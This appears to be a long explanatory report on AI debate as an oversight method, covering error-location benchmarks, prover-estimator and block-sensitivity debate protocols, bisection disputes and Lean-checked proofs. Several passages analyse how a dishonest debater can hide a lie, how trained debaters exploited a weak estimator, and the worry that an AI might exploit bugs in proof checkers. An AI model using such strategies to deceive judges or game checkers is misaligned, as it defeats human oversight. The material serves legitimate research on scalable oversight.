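### How well language models locate errors

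An AI debater might find flaws that people miss. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 measured how well language models locate errors in proofs and papers. To score the answers, the researchers had to know where at least some errors were, so these tests don't include arguments whose flaws nobody can find. But some of them compare how well a model notices that an argument is wrong with how well it locates the error.

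*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions that three leading models wrote to recent mathematics competition problems. Human experts spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps and marked 42% of them wrong. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used proofs that an older model, GPT-4o, wrote for 350 olympiad problems and 200 university-level ones. In both tests, models had to classify each proof as correct or incorrect and identify the first wrong step in the incorrect ones. The models tested on *Hard2Verify* included the three that wrote its solutions.

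| Test | Model | Correct verdict on the proof | Correct verdict and first wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandit and colleagues | GPT-5 | 89.7% | 70.6% |
| Pandit and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7% | 52.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, olympiad | GPT-5.4 | 88.3% | 72.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, olympiad | DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 71.1% | 48.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, university | GPT-5.4 | 87.0% | 75.0% |

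The figures from Pandit and colleagues give equal weight to correct and flawed proofs, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. But in both tests, models were clearly worse at locating errors than at detecting them. For 56 of the 350 olympiad proofs, GPT-5.4 correctly rejected the proof but named the wrong step. In a debate, it would have been right to dispute the conclusion but would have attacked the wrong part of the argument. Naming a later error instead of the first would also count as a failure here, although it might be enough to win a debate.

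Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 break each proof into small inferences and check suspicious ones, partly with the proof-checking language Lean. This raised its score for locating the first error in olympiad proofs from 72.3% to 81.4%. When they stopped breaking proofs into small inferences but kept other parts of the system, the score fell to 60.9%.

Errors in whole research papers were much harder to find. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used language models to insert errors into peer-reviewed machine-learning papers, creating 713 test cases in which the error invalidated a central claim. GPT-5, the best of the five models tested, ranked the inserted error among its top three suspected errors in only 19.2% of cases and among its top ten in 39.1%. An honest debater with ten suspected errors would still have to work out which one to raise.

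In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, on the proofs from Hard2Verify and on 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected. On the competition proofs, the model found around 90% of the wrong steps over repeated attempts, whether it read the whole proof at once or checked it in self-contained pieces. On the longer papers, checking in pieces found significantly more of the known errors. Repeated attempts produced more false alarms, because the researchers counted a step as wrong if any attempt flagged it.

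Newer models have become better at locating errors in long arguments, but the latest tests don't show how much better. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a test on 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, with 717 known issues, or about 3.6 per paper. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 issues per paper, while the other ten models reported between 2 and 7. The scoring didn't penalise extra reports, which gave Astra an advantage. Some of Astra's extra reports may have described real errors that nobody had recorded, but a debater that raises many false objections would lose credibility or, under Barnes and Christiano's rules, part of its score.

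In *MathCoPilot* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rejected deliberately flawed proofs of two theorems about differential equations. These four cases give little indication of how often the models would reject such proofs.

*Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested something closer to the position of an honest debater. GPT-6 Astra had to locate the errors in other models' reasoning on problems those models had got wrong, without seeing the correct answers. A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, checked a sample of 48 of the locations and confirmed 42 as real errors. No human checked them, and the two models may share blind spots because they come from the same company. The errors were also ordinary mistakes, whereas a dishonest debater would choose its claims so that the opponent couldn't tell which one was false.

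## Debate protocols that sample for a flaw nobody has located

A debater who can't tell which claim is false can still pick one at random. This hardly helps against the arguments that Barnes and Christiano learned to build in their physics debates, because such an argument may contain one false claim among a thousand true ones. A random pick is far more useful if the conclusion can't be false unless many of the supporting claims are false too. Two debate protocols rely on arguments of this kind. They don't require anyone to find the flaw, but an honest debater can't use arguments that a few errors could overturn.

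### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues published prover-estimator debate in 2025 and revised it in 2026. One AI system, the prover, breaks a question into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only gives the probability of each possible answer, and the prover then has to show where those estimates are wrong. In the debate below, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the correct answer is yes.
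2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the question into q smaller ones. A rule fixed in advance turns the answers to these into an answer to the original question.
3. Bob states a probability for every possible combination of answers to the smaller questions. The referee draws one combination at random according to these probabilities and applies the rule. If Alice said "too low", Alice scores the result (1 for yes, 0 for no) minus Bob's earlier probability. If Alice said "too high", the score has the opposite sign.
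4. Alice picks one of the smaller questions, and the debate continues with that question and Bob's probability for it.
5. After d splits, a human answers the question that is left, and the referee scores Bob's last probability against that answer.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also starts with a small bonus, which is larger on average when Bob gave her answer a higher probability.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims that must all be true, and neither she nor Bob knows which one is false. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. Each subclaim is then 90% likely to be true, yet the main claim is certainly false, as Bob said at the start. Alice now has to pick a subclaim and bet that 90% is too low or too high. If she says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, which averages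 zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero, so Alice can't expect to profit unless she knows which subclaim is false.

An honest Alice has a harder job than in ordinary debate, because a dishonest Bob could deny a true claim and spread the error across the subclaims so that each estimate is almost right. The honest argument therefore has to be *ρ-stable*, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. A conjunction of ten claims has ρ = 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to be wrong, as in Bob's reply above.

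If the argument is ρ-stable, Bob's largest error shrinks by at most a factor of ρ at each split. The protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ each time to make up for this. With ρ = 4 and three splits, if Bob starts out completely wrong, he saves 1/256 on Alice's bonus but loses at least 1/64 later.

### What the theorem guarantees

An honest Alice who can answer every subclaim, and whose argument is ρ-stable, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. Against any other Alice, some Bob can hold the average score to at most

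P(Alice's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that shrinks as Bob does more computing. This limit holds even if Alice's argument is unstable. An unstable argument may therefore fail to establish a truth, but Alice can't gain by using one to defend a falsehood.

The limit is an average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee a correct verdict on any particular one. Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other finds the best reply. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he can adapt to her changing strategy.

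The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't provide one. It starts with a Bob who treats all combinations of answers as equally likely, and corrects his probabilities whenever a test based on Alice's behaviour can distinguish them from the true answers. Each correction requires the true answers, so nobody can carry out the procedure.

The Bob in the proof may also be enormous. Its size grows in proportion to

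q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question. Take ten subclaims per split, three splits and ρ = 4, and suppose the developers want Alice to be right 95% of the time. The theorem then needs η to be about 0.00004, and the formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁹ for each bit of the question. The whole argument ends in only 1,000 questions for a human, so asking them all would be far cheaper. The proof is informative about how costs grow in very deep arguments, but not about what a debate of practical size would cost. The same target also requires that Alice can answer every subclaim, and that the argument is stable, for all but about 4 questions in 100,000.

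Training may not lead to the predicted equilibrium. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran controlled experiments on prover-estimator games, and the agents settled into degenerate strategies that either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or made the exchange uninformative.

### Does this resolve obfuscation?

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol on the AI Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Beth Barnes replied that the technical work was impressive but shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes also found the paper's title, which includes the phrase "avoiding obfuscation", a bit misleading and expected the next version to change it, but the 2026 revision kept the title.

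Jacob Pfau asked Barnes to explain. The paper shows that obfuscation threatens only completeness, an honest debater's ability to win with a true claim, and Pfau thought this would be news to most people who knew about the problem. Barnes answered that it had always been a completeness problem. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but then also ignores some honest ones. The original task was to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and Barnes didn't think the protocol did so for the original examples.

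A small calculation supports Barnes. Suppose an honest Alice has a correct proof with 1,000 steps, and the protocol runs with ρ = 4 and a single split. Bob falsely says that the theorem is wrong and that exactly one unknown step is to blame, which would make each step 99.9% likely to be right. Alice can only pick a step and say "too low", which earns her 0.001 when the human confirms the step. Bob's lie has saved him 1/16, so he does better by lying. An honest Bob would give the same reply to an obfuscated proof, so nobody could tell from the scores which proof was sound. The protocol removes the reward for obfuscation by removing it for honest arguments with the same structure too.

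Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that in the theory both have the same heuristics, as if they were copies of one model. If Alice were a stronger or very different model, Bob might have no defence. Charlie Steiner raised the problem of judges with a systematic bias, such as rating negatively worded claims as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could word them to make the judge's answers inconsistent, then score points whether Bob disagreed with the judge or contradicted earlier estimates. Irving called bias a big issue and said it could give a wrong result even if people answered every question in the full argument.

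### Fractional block sensitivity

In October 2026, Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, presented a protocol in which Bob decides which subclaim to check by working out how many wrong answers a false conclusion would require, without estimating anything.

Alice splits a claim into q subclaims and states an answer to each. A set of subclaims is a *sensitive block* if changing Alice's answers to exactly those subclaims would change her conclusion. If her conclusion is false, the subclaims she answered wrongly form a sensitive block, because correcting them would correct the conclusion.

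The *fractional block sensitivity* of Alice's answers is the solution to a linear program, which means maximising a sum under constraints that are also sums. Each sensitive block B gets a weight w_B of zero or more, and the aim is to

maximise Σ w_B over all sensitive blocks,

subject to Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the blocks that contain subclaim i, for every i.

For example, suppose a conclusion holds if at least two of three subclaims are true, and Alice says that all three are. Any two subclaims then form a sensitive block. If each of the three pairs has a weight of 1/2, the weights on each subclaim add up to exactly 1, because each subclaim is in two pairs. The three weights sum to 3/2, the largest possible total.

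Those weights also give the best strategy for hiding a lie. A liar who picks one of the three pairs at random and answers both of its subclaims wrongly makes each subclaim false with probability 2/3. In general, if the fractional block sensitivity is ρ, a liar can keep every subclaim's probability of being false at or below 1/ρ, but cannot keep all of them below 1/ρ.

Every linear program has a dual, a companion problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives each subclaim a weight tᵢ of zero or more, and the aim is to

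minimise t₁ + … + t_q,

subject to Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over the subclaims in each sensitive block.

In the example, a weight of 1/2 on each subclaim meets the condition and again gives a total of 3/2. Bob samples according to these weights, picking subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the wrong answers form a sensitive block, whose weights sum to at least 1. Bob therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ, without knowing which answers are wrong.

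For a vote, the solution is a simple formula. If a conclusion needs at least m supporting papers and Alice claims v, the conclusion can be false only if at least v − m + 1 of those v claims are false. The dual spreads its weight evenly over the v claims, and

ρ = v / (v − m + 1).

A majority of 99 papers means m = 50.

| Papers that Alice says support the conclusion | False claims needed | ρ | Chance that one check finds a lie |
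|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 18% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |

With two thirds of the papers in support, ρ approaches 4 as the number of papers grows, which gives the one-in-four chance from the earlier example. With 50 of 99 papers in support, Bob still has to check all 50 to be sure. A conjunction of n claims has v = m = n, so ρ = n.

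Some subclaims affect the conclusion more than others. Suppose a drug deserves approval if it is safe and most of 99 trials found that it works, and Alice says that it is safe and that 66 trials found a benefit. One false answer about safety would change the conclusion, but it would take 17 false answers about trials to do the same. The dual gives safety a weight of 1 and each of the 66 trials a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 4.9. Bob therefore checks safety about 20% of the time and any particular trial about 1.2% of the time. Uniform sampling from the 67 claims would check safety only 1.5% of the time. This argument would count as fragile under the robustness condition that Chen and colleagues require for their single-prover proofs, because that condition counts all answers equally.

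### The October 2026 protocol

Everyone agrees beforehand on the rule for combining answers, a limit ρ, and the number of splits d. Alice then answers the main question, and the debate continues as follows.

1. Alice splits the current question into q smaller ones and answers them all. If the rule doesn't turn these answers into the answer Alice gave before, Alice loses.
2. Bob solves the dual linear program. If its value is above ρ, Alice loses.
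3. Bob picks one of the smaller questions at random, using the dual weights, and it becomes the current question.
4. After d splits, a human answers the last question. Alice wins if the human's answer matches Alice's, and otherwise loses.

If Alice's answer to the main question is false, each split leads Bob to another false answer with probability at least 1/ρ, unless Alice breaks a rule and loses at once. After d splits, the probability that Alice loses is at least

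ρ^(−d).

An honest Alice always wins if she can answer every subclaim and has an argument within the limit. The referee can therefore reject Alice's answer after one loss, and can repeat the debate until a liar would almost certainly have lost.

This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Honesty is also a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is the best choice for each side whatever the other does, so Bob doesn't have to adapt to Alice. It doesn't matter whether Alice knows where the flaw is, because Alice has to commit to all the answers before Bob picks one at random.

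Bob needs only the rule and Alice's stated answers, so an ordinary program could play his part even against a far more capable Alice. The linear program may have as many as 2^q − 1 constraints if the rule is irregular, but the formula above is enough for a vote of any size. People must still be able to see that each split is valid, meaning that correct answers to the smaller questions would settle the larger one.

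### How many debates it takes

The table compares q^d, the number of questions at the bottom of the whole argument, with roughly 3ρ^d, the number of debates needed to catch a lie with 95% probability. Each debate uses at most one human answer.

| ρ | q | d | Questions at the bottom | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99 | 3 | 970,299 | 190 |
| 10 | 99 | 3 | 970,299 | 3,000 |
| 99 | 99 | 3 | 970,299 | 2.9 million |
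| 4 | 99 | 5 | 9.5 billion | 3,100 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 3,100 |

When ρ is much smaller than q, random sampling takes far fewer human answers than asking every question. When the two are equal, as in a conjunction, it takes more. The last row matches the formal-logic version of an obfuscated argument with ten levels of splitting.

The number of levels in an argument matters more than the number of subclaims. An argument that ends in a million questions could split each claim into 1,000 subclaims over two levels, or into ten over six levels. With ρ = 4, a liar loses at least one debate in 16 with two levels, but possibly only one in 4,096 with six. A debater should therefore bring together as much evidence as possible at each level and use few levels.

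The calculation treats human answers as correct by definition. If people unpredictably got 5% of the final questions wrong, an honest Alice would lose 5% of debates in the example with ρ = 4 and three splits, and a liar would lose about 6.4%. One loss would no longer prove that Alice lied, and telling the two apart with 95% reliability would take about 3,000 debates instead of 190.

### Why no black-box protocol does much better

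Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound that nearly matches their protocol. They assume that every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, and that all the questions at the bottom are different. The checker in their proof has every advantage: it sees the whole argument, can question Alice freely and has an honest Bob's help. To reach the right conclusion with an error probability of at most δ, it still needs at least

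(1 − 2δ) × ρ^d

answers from the judgement oracle. With ρ = 4, three splits and δ = 5%, this is 58 answers, compared with about 190 in the protocol.

The proof uses the liar's side of the linear program. No matter how a checker spreads its questions, some sensitive block receives at most a fraction 1/ρ^d of them, and the checker will usually miss a lie there. In a conjunction of ten claims, for example, at least one claim receives no more than a tenth of the checks.

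The bound counts every query to the oracle, including Bob's predictions of what a human would say. It therefore doesn't conflict with doubly-efficient debate, which needs at most one human answer. The debaters may then have to work through all q^d questions themselves, which Li and colleagues consider infeasible in most cases.

To beat the bound, a protocol would have to use something about human judgement other than its answers. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read "the code" of human judgement, as classical proof systems require. Some weaker assumption about judgement might still help. They also ask whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, an ability their own protocol doesn't need.

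### Which arguments qualify

The best candidates are conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, as in empirical science and some legal disputes. Barnes thought the honest side in the physics debates might have done better with more independent lines of evidence, but nobody had tested this.

Independent evidence can also make an unstable argument stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving adapt a method from John von Neumann, who combined unreliable components by majority vote. If each of five studies has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. If all five rely on the same data and are wrong together whenever it is faulty, the chance remains 10%. Prover-estimator debate doesn't check for independence, so a developer who relies on this method has to establish independence another way, and a mistake in doing so could let a false conclusion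 through.

Sometimes a weaker claim qualifies where a stronger one doesn't. The claim that a program passes all 100 of its tests has ρ = 100, while the claim that it passes at least 90 has ρ of about 9. But the weaker claim doesn't help someone worried about a single security hole.

A limit on ρ also rejects true conclusions with narrow support. Suppose the limit is 4 and Alice knows that 60 of 99 papers support a conclusion. Her honest answers would have ρ = 5.5, so she would lose at once. Falsely claiming that six more papers support it would bring ρ under the limit, and Bob would pick one of those six only 9% of the time, so Alice reaches the true conclusion more often by exaggerating the evidence.

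These protocols don't suit long proofs, because every step of a proof has to be right. Barnes made this objection to prover-estimator debate, and the later lower bound shows that random checks can't overcome it. Bisection can handle computations in which every step has to be right, because the honest party can work out which half is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and debate only the claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

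Irving pointed out that stability isn't enough if Alice can't answer the subclaims. One could create plenty of apparent evidence for almost any argument by rewriting it with polynomials, which spread an error over many values. The new subclaims would be stable, but nobody would know whether they were true.

Some knowledge may have no suitable argument to support it. Barnes cites Christiano's example of an AI system that learns to translate a language without seeing translated text. The system may be able to recognize a correct translation without having a short, stable argument that would persuade a person. Pfau proposed testing less extreme cases with questions such as whether a textbook proves one theorem by using another, when the debaters have seen the proof and the judge hasn't. The debaters would have to argue about which proof is more natural, and Pfau found it unclear what would count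 as independent evidence for that.

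## What makes a flaw findable, and when an argument can be given that form

Random checks find a lie only when a false conclusion needs many false claims beneath it. Bisection can find one wrong step among a trillion correct ones. The disputes in which it does so, between servers and on blockchains, meet four conditions:

- Each state has exactly one correct successor.
- The referee can check the last step exactly and cheaply.
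- The honest party can compute every intermediate claim.
- Each claim means the same to both parties and to the referee.

| Case | One correct successor | Exact, cheap last step | Honest party can compute every claim | Shared meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refereed delegation and rollups | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neural networks on ordinary GPU software | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Doubly-efficient debate | If people answer consistently | One human answer | Assumed | Assumed |
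| Human physics debates | Each question has one right answer | Sometimes | Often not | Often not |

### Taking the conditions away

Suppose the adding machine could either add or subtract the counter at each step. Two honest servers could both reach (9, 1) after step 3, and then one could report 10 and the other 8. The referee would find that both last steps follow the rule, so it couldn't name a winner. Honest servers whose GPUs round differently can disagree in a similar way. Developers can usually prevent this by specifying every free choice in the input or the software.

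If the last step is too big for the referee, the parties can often divide it further, as opML divides a matrix multiplication into processor instructions. Mistakes by the referee are more dangerous. Random mistakes make the honest party lose an occasional dispute, and asking several people to judge reduces them. A consistent mistake, such as always misreading one kind of claim, can make the honest party lose every dispute, because a dishonest party can make the dispute end at a false claim of that kind.

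Shared meaning is easy to overlook because computations have it automatically. The step function alone determines what each bit in a state does next. In a debate, a commitment would fix the wording of a claim but not its meaning. The debater who used "the iceberg" in two senses could have hashed the argument at the start and still switched between them. Cross-examination can settle such definitions, but only those that somebody thinks to ask about.

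Honest debaters in the physics experiments knew that a conclusion was false but couldn't tell which half of the argument to attack. A dispute about arithmetic isolates this difficulty from the ambiguous words and inattentive judges that also caused problems in those debates.

### Looking for the factors of 8,051

One party claims that 8,051 is prime, and an honest party denies it. They agree to settle it by trial division. They need to test only numbers up to the square root, which gives 88 candidates, from 2 to 89. The state records the last candidate tested and whether any candidate so far has divided 8,051 exactly. The dishonest party always records that none has.

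| Round | Candidates tested so far | Honest party's note | Do the parties agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 45 | No factor | Yes |
| 2 | 2 to 67 | No factor | Yes |
| 3 | 2 to 78 | No factor | Yes |
| 4 | 2 to 83 | Factor found | No |
| 5 | 2 to 80 | No factor | Yes |
| 6 | 2 to 81 | No factor | Yes |
| 7 | 2 to 82 | No factor | Yes |

The parties agree up to 82 and disagree at 83. The referee divides 8,051 by 83, gets exactly 97 and rejects the claim that the number is prime. Seven rounds are the most that 88 candidates can require. The honest party did 88 divisions and the referee did one. (The honest party could also have skipped the rounds by naming 83 at once.)

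If the number instead has 2,048 bits, like RSA-2048, there are up to 2¹⁰²⁴ candidates, or about 10³⁰⁸. The dispute would take at most 1,024 rounds, and the referee would still do only one division, which takes a computer a tiny fraction of a second. Each state still has one correct successor, and everyone still agrees on what division means. But the honest party would have to test half the candidates just to answer the first question. At a billion billion divisions a second, that would take about 10²⁹⁰ seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so nobody could play the honest side.

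A different trace makes the same question easy. Dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by 8,051 leaves 2,274 instead of the 1 that a prime would leave, and a computer can find this remainder in 12 steps. It starts from 2. Each step squares the current number, doubles the result if the next binary digit of 8,050 is 1, and keeps only the remainder after division by 8,051. The last step squares 460 to get 211,600, which leaves 2,274. A dispute over these steps would take at most four rounds.

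For a 2,048-bit number, the calculation has 2,047 steps, so a dispute would take 11 rounds. A laptop can compute the whole trace in well under a second. Almost every composite number leaves a remainder other than 1, so an honest party can nearly always win without knowing any of the number's factors.

Whether a flaw is findable therefore depends on both the question and how someone breaks it down. In refereed delegation, the client chooses the program before the servers start. But in a debate about physics, the debater who wants to hide a flaw also chooses the steps of the argument, and can choose steps that nobody can evaluate.

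### How much the honest party has to know

The trace of a computation is a conjunction of T claims, one for each step. Its fractional block sensitivity is therefore T, the highest possible value, which makes it as fragile as an argument can be. Li and colleagues recommend being suspicious of any argument that is highly sensitive to single pieces of evidence and also relies on fuzzy human judgement at each step. A trace is highly sensitive in this way, but checking its steps does not require fuzzy judgement.

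Bisection copes with this because the honest party says in every round which half is wrong. Suppose the false trace has one wrong step, and the honest party picks the correct half with probability p in each round, independently of the others. The probability that it reaches the wrong step is

p^(log₂ T).

| Chance of picking the correct half | 1,024 steps | About a million steps | About a trillion steps |
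|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion |
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 50%, the formula gives 1/T, so a party that has to guess does no better with bisection than by checking one random step. Even a fairly good sense of where the error lies isn't enough for a long argument. A server that has run the program belongs in the bottom row for a trace of any length, but it must first execute all T steps.

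The other conditions also matter, but engineers have found ways to restore them or work without them. They can fix the order of additions, divide the last step or question separate copies of a model. Nobody has found a general substitute for an honest party that can work out the intermediate claims. The sampling protocols work without such a party only by rejecting arguments that a few errors could overturn.

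### Is all reasoning computation?

One objection is that any AI reasoning could be written as a trace, and so could in principle be checked. The objection assumes the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that one computer can imitate another with at most a polynomial slowdown. Brown-Cohen and Irving's model with two oracles rests on the same assumption. Quantum computers may be an exception, but current AI systems run on ordinary processors.

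They reply that the checkable version may still be too long to produce. This can happen with powers far smaller than their t¹⁰⁰. Suppose an AI system reaches a conclusion in t steps, where t is a billion, and a computer can write out a billion checkable steps a second. Writing out the checkable version takes about nine hours if it has t^1.5 steps, 32 years if it has t² steps, and 32 billion years if it has t³ steps. All three slowdowns are polynomial, so we can't tell from the thesis which to expect.

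The objection also proves less than it seems to. The simplest way to divide a neural network's reasoning into small steps is to list its additions and multiplications, as systems for resolving disputes over inference do. A person could check any one of these operations, but the network's answer can be false even if all of them are correct. To show that the answer is true, the steps have to be reasons for it, and the thesis doesn't guarantee that a network's calculation corresponds to any list of reasons short enough to write down.

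### Arguments that a computer can check

Mathematicians can already write their reasoning as checkable steps. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked, usually by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Most mathematicians who write such proofs use Lean, whose kernel, a small program, checks every step.

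An obfuscated argument can't be fully formalised in Lean, because each claim needs its own proof, and a false claim has none unless Lean itself is faulty. Someone could leave a gap or assume the claim as an axiom, but Lean can list every gap and axiom on which a theorem depends. Formalisation thus removes the need for an honest opponent to point out a doubtful step, because a computer checks every step.

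The author has to do much more work in return. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and came to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

Two months later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's AI system, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which govern how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib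 communities certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

People could therefore establish that the proof was right even though they could not have read it in a lifetime. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the exported proof takes up about 62 gigabytes. One checking program accepted its 1.47 million definitions and theorems in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, using 64 processor threads, and another took 28 minutes.

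A phone couldn't run the checking program, but its owner could hire two servers to run it and settle any disagreement by bisection. The faster check used about three and a half hours of processor time in total, or tens of trillions of instructions, so a dispute would take about 45 rounds. The parties would also have no trouble agreeing on the input, because dozens of people who compiled Alpöge's code got the same exported file.

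This depends on the checking program being correct. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in newly found bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner hadn't seen one try to do so unasked. Lean's developers recommend running several independently written checkers, since a false proof would have to pass all of them. Breitner also created con-leche, the faster program in Sutherland's test, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof if set theory is consistent.

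The Riemann proof also suggests that the first checkable version of an argument may be far longer than necessary. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a successful check of a version that appeared on 25 November and has 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. But this is one case from a field with exact definitions, and it doesn't show that every truth an AI system can recognise has a proof of manageable length.

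A correct proof doesn't necessarily help people understand why the theorem is true, though a referee who only needs a verdict can do without that understanding. Rubinstein's guide to the argument for the zeta function ran to 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove.

### What stays in words

Lean can't check whether a formal statement says what its author meant. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3,

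aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly harmless because nobody could prove the statement. It would be worse to try to exclude zero but write a < 0 instead of a > 0, because no natural number meets that condition. The theorem would then be true but empty, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is unusually easy to trust. In Mathlib, Lean's main library, it is one line of code, which means that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis 16 months before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have worded it to suit the proof. Experts in number theory had reviewed Mathlib's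 version, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

Few statements have had as much scrutiny. AI has now produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Xena, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem's formal statement means, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 theorems, and in about 38 cases the code didn't include a statement of the main theorem of the paper it accompanied. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily have assumed so.

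Formal proofs about software have the same limit. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project began with fuzz tests, which run a program on many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software automatically converted these tests into formal statements, and Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the original tests had missed.

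A fuzz test can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, while a proof covers them all. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that cover inputs under 64 megabytes on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They show that the test programs for these 239 entry points exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. This doesn't establish that a library does its job, and a decompression library that returned an empty file for every input might well meet the same standard.

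Richer statements need more human attention. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents prove security properties of the code behind Signal, a messaging app. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which define the security properties and the processor's behaviour. Reviewers therefore have to read only one line for every 250 that the computer checks, but at a minute a line, that would still take more than ten working weeks. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions. Their company sells help with this, but the Signal figures support their point.

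Many claims people might want AI systems to debate have no formal statement. Lean could check the statistics in the caffeine study, but nobody has formally defined what counts as a clear methodological flaw.

The puzzle about melting ice is easier to formalise. Let m be the mass of the ice and ρ the density of the water. Floating ice displaces a volume m/ρ of water, and its meltwater fills the same volume, so the water level doesn't change. In this form, a debater has to say whether m includes the trapped air, and can no longer use "the iceberg" in two senses. Lean could easily check the algebra. But a real iceberg is fresh water floating in the sea, where a cubic metre of water weighs about 1,025 kilograms instead of 1,000. Its meltwater fills about 2.5% more volume than the seawater it displaced, so the level rises slightly. The proof with a single ρ would still be valid, but somebody would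 have to notice that it applies to ice floating in fresh water, not to an iceberg in the sea.
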